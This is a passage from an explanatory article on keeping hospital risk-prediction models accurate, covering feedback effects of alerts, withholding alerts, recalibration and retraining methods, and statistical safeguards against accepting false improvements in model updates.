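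Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those without one, because it left fewer patients without an appointment. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for extreme predictions in ordinary records would be reasonable for this model. That approach still relies on conditional exchangeability, and they left it to future users to simulate cases where the assumption fails. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, similarly notes that causal monitoring works only if the model's effect is identifiable, meaning that the available data are enough to determine it.

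### Estimating the effect of treatment

Another approach is to include treatment as an input to the model, so that it can predict each patient's risk with and without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues call this "prediction under intervention". The hospital could then compare treated patients' outcomes with their predicted risk under treatment, and successful care would no longer look like a false alarm.

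However, adding a column for treatment can make predictions worse. Suppose that before the alert existed, doctors gave 1,000 patients a strong antibiotic because they looked ill, and 14% deteriorated, compared with 4% of the other 9,000. A model trained on these records may learn that the antibiotic raises risk. When an alert later leads a doctor to prescribe it, the patient's predicted risk goes up while her true risk goes down. Avoiding this requires data from randomized trials or a record of everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, which few prediction models have.

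Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, leave the model as it is and correct its measured accuracy instead. They separate the alert's effect on treatment from the treatment's effect on patients:

Effect of alert = (E₁ × T₁) − (E₀ × T₀)

Corrected PPV = observed PPV − (effect of alert / share of patients flagged)

T₀ and T₁ are the shares of all patients treated before and after the alert goes live. E₀ and E₁ are the changes in risk that treatment causes among those treated, so they are negative when treatment helps. At the invented hospital, T₀ is zero because the routine is new. Afterward, staff treat 720 patients, or 7.2% of admissions, and prevent 200 deteriorations among them, so E₁ is −27.8 percentage points. The alert's effect across all admissions is therefore −2.0 percentage points. It flags 13.5% of admissions, so the corrected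 positive predictive value is 14.8% + (2.0 / 13.5), or 29.6%.

The same correction raises sensitivity from the measured 66.7% back to 80%, because it counts the 200 prevented deteriorations as cases the alert caught. Negative predictive value needs no correction as long as the model affects care only through its alerts.

The paper covers four scenarios of increasing difficulty:

| Scenario | What happens when the alert goes live |
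|---|---|
| A | A new treatment arrives with it, as at the invented hospital |
| B | More patients get an existing treatment, and nobody loses it |
| C | More patients get an existing treatment, but some who would have had it before no longer do |
| D | As in C, but something else, such as a new blood test, also leads staff to treat more patients |

Scenario D is probably the most realistic, but it requires a further assumption. The new blood test changes the care of unflagged patients, so the method takes their risk from records that predate the alert and assumes it hasn't since changed for other reasons. If it has, the correction will be wrong, and monitoring is meant partly to detect such changes.

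Ansari and colleagues altered the records behind a published ward deterioration model to simulate staff acting on its alerts. The model's AUROC fell from 0.86 to as low as 0.24 when staff always responded and treatment always worked. A committee would think the model ranked patients backward, although its predictions had not changed.

The correction was then tested on a million simulated patients, each assigned to one of 100 simulated clinicians. The simulation was run 100 times, with variation in how strongly the alerts influenced treatment. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and uncorrected positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios.

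This test was easier than a real hospital would be. The simulated clinicians could see facts about patients that the model could not, but those facts were set to have no effect on treatment decisions, so nothing like the mottled skin in the earlier example could bias the results. The paper does calculate how much such a bias would matter. If the hospital underestimated the treatment's benefit by five percentage points, for example, the corrected positive predictive value would be 27.0% instead of 29.6%. That error is modest, but it grows with the number of extra patients staff treat because of the alert.

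The method also assumes a yes-or-no outcome and one prediction per patient or hospital stay. It doesn't yet cover repeated predictions, such as those from a deterioration alert that recalculates its score through the night.

### Outcomes and scores from before treatment

Treatment can't change the result of a blood sample taken before it began, so a hospital could judge a sepsis alert by whether blood drawn at the time of the alert grew bacteria. But this is an imperfect measure of sepsis, since many patients with bacteria in their blood never become dangerously ill and many with sepsis have negative cultures. Staff may also order the test mainly for flagged patients, which would leave cases the alert missed uncounted. Statisticians call this verification bias. No such test exists for the deterioration alert, because deterioration is a future event that treatment is meant to prevent.

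A related approach keeps the usual outcome but counts only the scores that came before treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, applied it to the first Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan. They examined 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the highest score up to a cutoff, then repeated this with earlier and earlier cutoffs. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that staff already suspected sepsis.

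| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance with the earliest cutoff. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, staff had placed one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so its apparent ability to predict sepsis probably came partly from doctors who had already recognized it.

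Earlier scores also rely on less information, which would make any model less accurate. To allow for this, the team built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's. Lack of data therefore seems to explain much but not all of the Epic model's drop. Lactate was the first order in 47% of cases, and doctors also order it for reasons other than suspected sepsis, so the cutoff may sometimes be too strict.

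*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers about eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model can therefore predict hours in advance that a patient will meet the definition without giving doctors new information.

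Counting only early scores shows whether a model could add to what clinicians know, but it doesn't recover Y(0). If early treatment stops a patient from meeting the sepsis criteria, she still counts as a patient without sepsis, so a correct early warning about her counts as false.

### Withholding some alerts at random

The most direct way to observe Y(0) is to switch the alert off for some patients. Suppose the hospital's software randomly suppresses 10% of alerts, which affects 135 flagged patients a year. Staff care for these patients as they would have without the model, and about 40 (29.6%) deteriorate. Of the 1,215 patients whose alerts go through, 180 (14.8%) deteriorate. Because the software assigns patients to the two groups at random, the hospital needs no assumptions about mottled skin or doctors' motives.

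The 95% confidence interval for a year's estimate runs from about 22% to 37%, which rules out 14.8% but is too wide to detect modest drift. Narrowing it to three percentage points either way would take more than six years. Withholding alerts also harms patients, since staff would have prevented about 20 of the 40 deteriorations if they had received the alerts.

Retraining on the altered records can lead to more deteriorations than withholding alerts from some patients. In the example, the alert was off every other year, and the hospital had 1,600 deteriorations over four years. If the hospital retrained only on patients whose alerts were withheld, the alert would probably stay on and the total would be about 1,280. Keeping the original model would lower the total to 1,200, but only because nothing else in the example changes. Withholding alerts is therefore justified only if the model would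 otherwise become seriously out of date.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this trade-off mathematically. A holdout set is a group of patients who get no risk score, and developers use their records to train the next version. If the group is too small, the new version will be inaccurate for everyone, and if it is too large, too many patients go without a score. Under assumptions that include steady drift and a benefit that depends on accuracy, the paper proves that the total cost for N patients can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) with a holdout set. If developers never update the model, or if they retrain it on patients whose care it influenced, the total cost grows at least in proportion to N.

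One worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout group was estimated, partly from synthetic data, at about 10,000 women, or 2.6%. The best size grows roughly with the square root of the population, so a small hospital has to withhold scores from a larger share of its patients. By that rule alone, a population of 10,000 would need a holdout group of about 1,600, or 16%. Sharing one group among many hospitals would lower this share, if their patients and care were similar enough.

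Random withholding can also go wrong if nurses who have seen many alerts learn which patients tend to trigger them and watch those patients more closely even when no alert comes. Assigning whole wards or hospitals to go without the alert would limit this, but those wards or hospitals may differ from the rest in other ways.

### The dispute over withholding alerts

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that hospitals have an ethical duty to consider holdout sets, because the alternatives can leave the whole population with worse predictions. Their argument assumes that going without a score does only limited harm to each patient in the holdout set. They concede that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital has to accept a less accurate model.

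Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, judge holdout groups by how soon and how badly a patient could be harmed. They are fairly sympathetic to withholding scores from SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates the risk of an emergency admission within a year, because family doctors weigh many other facts and a missing score is unlikely to cause immediate harm. They reject withholding scores from the Epic Sepsis Model, whose patients are already in the hospital and may need treatment within minutes. They argue that these patients cannot give meaningful consent, and that withholding their scores even with consent would be a "gross violation" of research ethics. By this reasoning, the deterioration alert should not have a holdout group either.

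Asking for volunteers does not solve the problem, even where patients can consent. People who volunteer differ from those who don't, so a model retrained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Random selection without consent avoids that bias, but patients would reasonably expect doctors to use any available score, and discovering that a hospital had withheld it could damage their trust.

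The case for withholding alerts is strongest when nobody knows whether they help. Researchers normally justify a randomized trial by equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues doubt that a holdout set can meet this standard for long, because withholding scores that have proved useful does harm, and a hospital should stop using a model whose scores have proved useless. But many hospitals use models whose benefit nobody has established. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a systematic review, found that most studies had measured accuracy on past records, not effects on care or patients' health.

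At Michigan, the Epic model's scores were no better than chance before doctors had begun to act. That weakens the objection to withholding its alerts, because patients might have lost little without them. The alerts could still have helped, since an alert can also speed up a doctor who already has suspicions, but their benefit is uncertain enough to justify a trial.

Small groups and stopping rules can limit the harm. The invented hospital could withhold 10% of alerts at launch and ask an independent committee to end the experiment once the difference between the groups passed a preset limit. With risks of 29.6% and 14.8%, the difference would probably pass that limit within about a year. A staggered launch, in which wards receive the alert in random order, avoids taking it away from anyone who already has it. Researchers in Wales used this design to study a model that predicts emergency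 admissions. Such trials are slow and expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

Stopping rules also make monitoring harder. Once the experiment has shown that the alert prevents deteriorations, the hospital can no longer justify withholding it, which was the only way to observe Y(0) directly. By then nurses may also rely on the alert and assume that a patient without one is safe, which would make withholding it more dangerous than it was at launch.

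Ansari and colleagues point out that a treatment's effect often stays stable over time, so a hospital may need to estimate it only once. If the launch experiment also recorded who received early treatment, it could supply that estimate, and the hospital could apply their correction in later years without withholding more alerts. The hospital would need a new estimate if staff began to respond more slowly or if a new antibiotic changed how well early treatment works.

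## Ways of updating a clinical model

Once a hospital has outcome data it trusts, it has to decide how much of the model to change. A small update, such as lowering every patient's predicted odds by the same factor, needs data from only a few patients but can correct only a simple error. Full retraining can correct more complicated errors, but with too few patients the model also overfits, meaning it learns chance patterns that won't recur.

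### Shifting the intercept

A logistic regression model adds up weighted inputs to get a patient's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. The sum starts from a constant, the intercept. The smallest update changes only this constant:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + a

Software estimates *a* by finding the value that makes recent patients' average predicted risk equal the share of them who had the outcome. This also works for a random forest or a neural network, because it requires only the model's output.

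Suppose again that deteriorations at the invented hospital fall from 5% of admissions to 2%, and nothing else changes. The shift is

a = ln(0.02 / 0.98) − ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −0.947

A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. The update lowers this to −1.79, which is a risk of about 14%.

Estimating a single number takes little data. In three months at the new rate, the hospital would see about 50 deteriorations. The 95% confidence interval for *a* would then run from about −1.24 to −0.65, which puts this patient's updated risk between 11% and 18%. That is imprecise, but even the top of the range is much closer to the true risk than 30%.

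### When an intercept shift is wrong

The calculation above is correct only if prevalence alone has changed. Deteriorations might instead have become rarer because the hospital was admitting healthier patients. Healthier patients already get lower scores, so lowering them again would count the same change twice.

Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, give an example in which the outcome became more common. A model of death within six months of a brain injury came from clinical trials in which 24% of patients died. In a later European survey, 34% died. The survey patients' inputs already accounted for the difference, so the best intercept shift was close to zero (−0.01). Calculating the shift from the two death rates would have raised a 30% prediction to more than 40%. Estimating *a* from recent patients' predictions and outcomes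 is therefore safer than calculating it from two prevalence figures.

Even a well-estimated shift can be wrong for many patients. If lactate tests have become routine, the scores of patients who are tested are now too high, while other patients' scores are still right. Lowering everyone's score would correct the average but leave tested patients' scores too high and make the others' too low. If deteriorations have become rarer because nurses respond to alerts, lowering scores could stop the alerts that are protecting patients.

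### Rescaling and partial revision

The next step up is logistic recalibration, which *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* traces to a 1958 proposal by the statistician David Cox:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

This is the same equation as the simple calibration curve used for monitoring, but here the team uses it to correct the scores. A slope *b* below 1 pulls extreme predictions toward the middle, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. The brain-injury model needed a slope of 1.25 and an intercept of about 0.13. With those values, a predicted risk of 5% becomes 3%, and one of 70% becomes 77%.

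As long as *b* is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it can't repair a fall in discrimination. That requires new weights for at least some inputs. In a partial revision, the team keeps the old score and adds a correction for the inputs that have changed:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds) + c × x

Suppose *x* is 1 for patients with an overnight lactate order and 0 for everyone else, and the old model added 0.8 to the log-odds of patients with an order. If the test has become routine and an order no longer suggests that a doctor is worried, the team should find that *c* is close to −0.8. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, a score of 22% for a patient with an order would fall to 11%, and scores for patients without an order would not change.

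More flexible models can also be partly updated. A team can retrain only the last layer of a neural network, as the Toronto researchers did when they adapted their model of hospital deaths to individual hospitals. In a random forest, a team can change the predicted risks at the ends of the trees' branches without changing the branches.

### Full retraining and the data it needs

Full retraining re-estimates all the weights. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested how much data this takes. Using data on US lung transplants from 2007–2009, they built a model to predict death within a year of the operation, then simulated updating it through 2015. Each quarter supplied about 456 patients, 60 of whom died.

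Quarterly recalibration improved the model's calibration and kept its AUROC at about 0.60, the same as without updates. Retraining the model by re-estimating all 15 parameters from the same 60 deaths lowered the AUROC to 0.57 and made the predictions far too extreme. Retraining never did better than recalibration, and did about as well only when each update used eight quarters of records, with about 480 deaths.

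If these results carried over to the deterioration alert, the two invented hospitals would need roughly this long to collect enough cases:

| Update | Numbers to estimate | Deteriorations | Hospital with 500 a year | Hospital with 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 1 | 60 or fewer | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 60 | 6 weeks | 4 months |
| Full retraining | 15 | 480 | 1 year | 2 years 5 months |

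A partial revision would fall somewhere in between, depending on how many weights the team re-estimates. A neural network with thousands of weights would probably need much more data than a 15-parameter regression. Slow outcomes also delay real updates. The simulation used each patient's one-year outcome as soon as the quarter ended, but a real transplant program would have to wait another year for it.

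In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang similarly concluded that shifting the intercept was more reliable than full refitting when the error was mostly the same for everyone and there were few recent outcomes.

### Testing for the smallest sufficient update

Choosing whichever update fits recent patients best would nearly always favor full retraining, because a model with more adjustable numbers can fit the same records more closely. Vergouwe and colleagues therefore proposed a sequence of tests that requires evidence for each additional change:

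1. Compare a fully re-estimated model with the original. If it does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare it with the original after an intercept shift. If it does not fit significantly better, shift only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the rescaled original. If it does not fit significantly better, rescale. If it does, use the re-estimated model.

This procedure was tried on a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is unlikely to cause harm. Such cancers made up 20% of the original cases but 49% of those in a new group of 278 men. In the first test, re-estimation improved the fit statistic by 326, compared with about 8 expected by chance. In the second, it improved the statistic by 7.3, compared with about 7 expected by chance. The procedure therefore chose the intercept shift. Full re-estimation would have overfitted, especially with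 data from only 100 men.

These tests work for regression models. Davis's 2019 dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, describes a test that works for any model with a yes-or-no outcome. It compares the accuracy of the available options, including no update, and allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. It then recommends the simplest option that performs about as well as the more complex ones.

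In simulations, this test usually recommended the update that suited the problem. It recommended no update when nothing had changed, an intercept correction when the outcome rate had changed, and refitting when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome had changed. On records from veterans' hospitals, small samples resulted in recommendations that may have been simpler than ideal.

Testing does not always prevent overfitting. In the lung transplant simulation, Vergouwe and colleagues' sequence of tests led to 12 updates over 24 quarters, but five of them were full refits on about 60 deaths each. The resulting AUROC was 0.575, hardly better than with refitting every quarter. Davis and colleagues also point out that such procedures test for statistical significance, not clinical importance. The recommended update may make no difference to any decision, or it may improve a model that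 is still too inaccurate to use, so a separate test is needed to show that the new version is good enough.

### Updating after every patient

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that can recalibrate a model after each patient. It starts with a probability distribution for *a* and *b*, centered on their current values. When a patient's outcome arrives, the software uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to the values that predicted it well. The narrower the starting distribution, the more slowly the model changes. A second version also assumes a small chance at every step that the correct values have just changed.

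The method comes with a mathematical guarantee about its average loss. The loss for one patient is −ln(q), where *q* is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A score of 22% costs 1.51 if the patient deteriorates and 0.25 if she doesn't. Feng and colleagues define two kinds of regret:

- Type I regret is how much worse the updated model's average loss is than that of the original model, left alone.
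- Type II regret is how much worse it is than that of the best series of updates anyone could have chosen in hindsight.

Updating too eagerly increases the first, and updating too slowly increases the second. For the simpler version of the method, Type I regret is at most on the order of

(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d)

where *d* is the number of parameters being updated and *T* is the number of patients. Leaving out constant factors, this is 0.022 for two parameters after 500 patients and 0.0017 after 10,000. With 20 parameters, it is still 0.012 after 10,000 patients, so the guarantee is much weaker for extensive updates. The second version adapts faster, but its limit includes an extra term that does not shrink to zero as patients accumulate.

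The guarantee holds however the patients or their risks change. It requires accurate outcome data and software that can return to the original model. It also covers only the average over the whole period, so an updated model can do worse than the original for a while, or for one group of patients throughout. In one simulation, recalibration reduced an index of calibration error (0 is perfect) to 0.18 for a group that made up 80% of patients, but the index was still 0.59 for the other 20%.

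The guarantee does not protect against feedback loops, because a version of the model that switched off a successful alert could still have a low average loss on the hospital's records. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such loops complicate updating.

A test of the method used 108,002 past admissions at the University of California, San Francisco, and a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The index of calibration error was 1.53 for the unchanged model, 0.69 with the simpler version of the method and 0.45 with the faster version. The AUROC hardly changed. Re-estimating the effects of age, smoking and previous COPD added almost nothing.

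Combining the original model with a continually retrained one raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92. The retrained model alone had the same AUROC but was less well calibrated. The combination also limits the damage from a bad retraining. In a simulation, the retrained model suddenly began learning from only the latest 30 patients, and its predictions deteriorated. The combined model also got worse, but it recovered as the software reduced the retrained model's weight.

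### Scheduled and triggered updates

Most hospitals that update a model will not do so after every patient. They can update on fixed dates or wait until monitoring finds a problem. Updating on fixed dates is simple to plan, but it may change a model that is working well. In a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updating made calibration slightly worse when the outcome rate was constant but helped when the rate was rising or falling.

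Triggered updating, in which a model is changed only when monitoring shows a need, avoids some unnecessary changes. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarizes a study by Davis and colleagues of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. They compared annual retraining with a system that monitored the model and tested for the smallest sufficient update. Over six years, the monitored model needed one retraining and two recalibrations, and it was better calibrated than the model retrained every year.

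*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a New York study, used a simpler rule for its COVID-19 model. Software checked the model on the latest 2,000 patients each time another 500 arrived, and updated it if its average calibration error exceeded three percentage points. All the updating methods tested gave similar AUROCs and large improvements in calibration. The team chose logistic recalibration, partly because it needs fewer patients, and found that shifting the intercept alone worked almost as well.

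The Toronto detector can trigger an update before outcomes are known, although retraining the model still requires those outcomes. Subasri and colleagues simulated updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days and updates triggered by the detector. The triggered updates used either the latest 7 to 270 days of data or all data collected so far.

Triggered updating significantly improved the model's performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. A trigger should help most during a sudden, severe disruption, so the result doesn't show that triggered updates work better than scheduled ones in ordinary years. The researchers also used past records to tune the detector's sensitivity, the amount of data and the length of training. A hospital would have to choose these settings before it knew what kind of shift was coming.

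A hospital can combine schedules and triggers. It could review its alert every quarter and hold an extra review whenever monitoring raised an alarm. The quarterly reviews would catch slow changes that never set off an alarm, and because "no update" would be one of the options, the hospital would not have to update the alert every quarter.

### Catastrophic forgetting and old data

A model retrained only on recent patients can lose what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the deterioration alert is a neural network, and the data team continues its training each September on the summer's patients. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on those patients, few of whom have influenza, but doesn't penalize new errors on last winter's patients. The network may therefore get worse at recognizing severe influenza just before the next flu season.

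Keeping old records in the training set reduces forgetting, but it slows adaptation. If the deterioration rate falls from 5% to 2% and the team retrains on three old years and one new one, the rate in its data averages 4.25%, so the new model's predicted risks will be about twice as high as they should be. The team could use all four years to estimate the weights, then set the intercept from the newest year alone.

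In the lung transplant study, keeping old records made little difference to recalibration but mattered more for full retraining. With quarterly updates, retraining on eight quarters of data instead of one raised the model's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.60.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared ways of choosing retraining data. They used glucose records from 496 children and young people with type 1 diabetes to predict in which weeks patients would have repeated, prolonged high blood sugar. They divided each of four datasets into six periods and simulated retraining after each one. The ranges below cover averages from four sets of analyses.

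| Training data | AUROC | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|
| First period only (no retraining) | 0.59–0.62 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest period only | 0.60–0.61 | 0.11 |
| Random sample from all past periods | 0.64–0.65 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.07–0.08 |

Retraining on the latest period did no better than leaving the model unchanged. Retraining on a random sample of all the past data, about as large as one period, did as well on AUROC as retraining on all of it. The variety of the records therefore seems to have mattered more than their number. Each patient appeared in only one period, so a single period contained only about 20 patients, while a random sample of weeks could include many more.

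Bilionis and colleagues also conclude that training on the latest period consistently widened gaps between groups of patients, but their averages only partly support this. The difference between boys and girls in the share of high-risk weeks detected was smallest with that method.

Updates can change individual predictions even when overall accuracy stays the same. In this study, up to 7% of predictions switched between high and low risk from one version to the next. At the invented hospital, a 7% rate would change the alert decision for about 700 admissions a year. Unstable predictions were more common for older children and for children from poorer families.

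The right amount of old data varies from model to model. In their paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues recommend replaying past records with different amounts of data to see how much the model forgets and how useful the older records still are. A hospital should also check whether old records use the same codes and tests as new ones. Records from before the alert went live have a lasting advantage because the alert did not influence them.

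### Training on one hospital's data

Local retraining fits a model to a hospital's own patients, tests and habits. The locally trained versions of Epic's sepsis model did well, although nobody has shown that local training was the reason. The main drawback is that a single hospital has few cases to train on. The hypothetical hospital with 200 deteriorations a year would need more than two years to collect enough for full retraining, and by then its oldest records might be out of date.

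A model trained on a narrow set of hospitals may also miss patterns that are rare there. In Toronto, the AUROC of a model built at community hospitals fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older when researchers moved it to academic hospitals. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both kinds of hospital, though the gain varied considerably among the community hospitals.

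A hospital can get some of both benefits by starting with a model trained at many hospitals and adjusting it on its own patients. A small hospital might adjust only the intercept, while a large one could retrain the last layer of a neural network. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could also update models together through health information exchanges, the networks hospitals use to share patient records.

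Davis and colleagues recommend that models used to compare the quality of care between hospitals be maintained centrally rather than updated locally. If every hospital recalibrated a readmission model to its own patients, the model's predictions would match each hospital's actual readmission rate, and a hospital with poor care would look as good as the rest.

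## Deciding whether an update is an improvement

The data team at the invented hospital has updated the deterioration alert. The new version caught 84% of deteriorations in recent patients, while the version on the wards caught 80%. The hospital should switch only if the new version will also do better on future patients, and the percentages don't establish that. The higher score may be due to luck, the team may have tuned the new version to the test patients, or the two versions may have been tested on different patients.

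### The best of many candidates

A team usually builds several new versions with different inputs, training periods and thresholds, then keeps the one that scores best on validation data, which are records held back from training. Suppose it builds 20 candidates, each of which would catch 80% of deteriorating patients in the long run, and tests them all on the same 100 deteriorations. Chance would typically move each measured sensitivity about four percentage points up or down. If the candidates' errors were unrelated, the best score would average about 87%, even though the winner is no better than the rest. Real candidates share many errors, so the exaggeration would be smaller but still present.

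Statisticians call this selection bias. If Δ̂(c) is the measured gain of candidate c over the current model, and E is the average over possible sets of validation data, then

E[max Δ̂(c)] ≥ max E[Δ̂(c)]

The left side is the average score gain of the winner, and the right side is the largest true gain among the candidates.

In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) tested a "naive" rule that accepted any update that scored higher than the current model on validation data. In experiments on five collections of clinical, other real-world and synthetic data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of accepted updates were false improvements, meaning they did no better than the current model on separate records. The share was 38% to 64% when the validation gain was half a percentage point or less, but at most 4% when the gain was above two points.

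### BRIDGE

BRIDGE is Sunaryono's procedure for screening out false improvements using only the records a team already has:

1. Divide the validation records into three parts.
2. Choose the best candidate on two parts and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat until each part has served once as the test, then pool the results.
3. Resample the pooled results 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies by chance.
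4. Accept the update only if the fifth percentile of those gains is above a margin of 0.005.
5. After accepting, choose the final version using all three parts.

The second step, cross-fitting, ensures that no record is used both to choose a candidate and to evaluate it. The third and fourth steps use a bootstrap lower bound to reject gains that are small or uncertain.

Sunaryono tested BRIDGE on existing records for 12 clinical tasks, such as predicting death in intensive care or identifying survey respondents who had had a stroke. Each task had 200 trials with different random samples, for a total of 2,400 decisions. The main measure was net benefit:

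Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients, and p is the risk at which acting becomes worthwhile. Sunaryono set p at 20%, which means the benefit of one true positive offsets the harm of four false positives. On this scale, the 0.005 margin is equivalent to five extra true positives per 1,000 patients with no extra false positives.

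| Rule | Updates accepted | False improvements | Accepted updates with gains above the margin, per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 2,266 | 453 (20.0%) | 62.4 |
| Choose on two-thirds of the data, test on one-third | 987 | 0 | 41.0 |
| Choose on half, test on half | 1,105 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Corrected t-test, choosing again in each split | 1,402 | 5 (0.4%) | 56.4 |
| BRIDGE | 1,199 | 0 | 49.9 |

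BRIDGE eliminated the false improvements but accepted only 80% as many worthwhile updates as the naive rule. In the other collections it accepted even fewer, and in one only 34% as many.

Other cautious rules did nearly as well. Reserving some data for testing also prevented every false improvement, though it accepted fewer good updates than BRIDGE. The t-test accepted more good updates than BRIDGE, but also five false improvements. Even without cross-fitting, the lower bound and the margin together accepted no false improvements on the clinical tasks. These results are stronger evidence for requiring a clear gain than for any one procedure.

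The clinical evidence is also weaker than the fall from 20.0% to 0% suggests. All 453 false improvements came from two American health surveys, and the reduction was not statistically significant across the six sources of data (p = 0.17). This was the second run, and the first, which used the same tasks but a different main measure, failed its preset criterion. The starting models used a 50% threshold even though the net benefit calculation assumed 20%, so part of the gain came from correcting the threshold. Accepted updates raised the number of flagged patients from 98 to 386 per 1,000.

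BRIDGE evaluates one update at a time and assumes that future patients will resemble those in the records. Sunaryono did not test it under dataset shift or over a long series of updates.

### Test data wear out

When a version fails a test, its developers may revise it and try again on the same patients. After several rounds, they may have unintentionally fitted it to the peculiarities of those patients. Hospitals can slow this with sequestered test data, which they keep from the developers and use only to judge versions. But even a list of which versions passed gives developers some information about the data.

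Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated 100 candidate updates that were all slightly worse than the rules allowed. When they tested every candidate on the same data, with a nominal 5% error rate per test, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates lowered this to 3.0%. Their simplest alternative is to choose one candidate in advance, test it once on new data and keep the current model if it fails. Another attempt then needs more new data or a testing plan that allowed for it from the start.

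Medical test data are expensive, so Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, looked for safe ways to reuse them. In their approach, developers learn only whether each version passed. A developer might respond to a pass and a failure with different versions, so there are two possible second versions, four possible third versions, and so on. Ten rounds of testing therefore involve 1,023 possible versions, although the developer submits only ten. The standard safeguard, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error allowance among all 1,023, which leaves each test a significance threshold of about 0.005%, so strict that few real improvements could pass.

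Feng and colleagues' methods are less strict. When a version passes, its share of the error allowance goes to later tests. Some also account for the similarity between successive versions, which share much of their training data. In experiments, the methods approved substantially more good updates than earlier approaches while still controlling errors. However, they assume that the test patients represent the people who will use the model. A hospital whose patients or treatments are changing would eventually need new test data even if reusing the old data did no harm.

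### When the new test is easier

New test data make scores harder to compare, because a version may score higher simply because its test patients are easier to classify. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, all researchers at the FDA, propose three measures to separate changes in the model from changes in the data. S(M|D) stands for the score of model M on test set D. When version V replaces version V − 1, and a new test set replaces the old one, the first two measures are:

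Learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_V₋₁ | D_V)

Potential = S(M_V₋₁ | D_V₋₁) − S(M_V₋₁ | D_V)

Learning is the new version's score on the new test set minus the old version's score on the same set. Potential is the old version's score on the old test set minus its score on the new one, so it is positive when the new set is harder. The change in score a team would ordinarily report is the new version's score on the new set minus the old version's score on the old set, which equals learning minus potential.

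In Burgon and colleagues' toy example, a score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in two different ways:

| | Old version, old test | Old version, new test | New version, new test | Learning | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Better model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the first case, the update achieved nothing. A team that has kept the old version could find this out with little effort by running it on the new patients.

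Retention, the third measure, is a weighted average of the new version's scores on all the earlier test sets. With the settings in the paper, each test set gets about 61% of the weight of the next newer one. Low retention can be a sign of catastrophic forgetting, but it matters only if patients like those in the old test sets still come to the hospital.

Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on a neural network that classified chest X-rays. They updated it four times while changing the mix of X-ray sources and equipment, using 1,050 patients for training and 300 for testing at each step. They ran each of three experiments 25 times:

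- With a gradual shift from one population to another, the AUROC and retention stayed fairly stable, and learning closely followed potential.
- With the same shift but only the last layer of the network free to change, the AUROC gradually fell. Learning never reached potential, while retention stayed fairly stable. The model had kept its old knowledge but could not adapt enough to the new patients.
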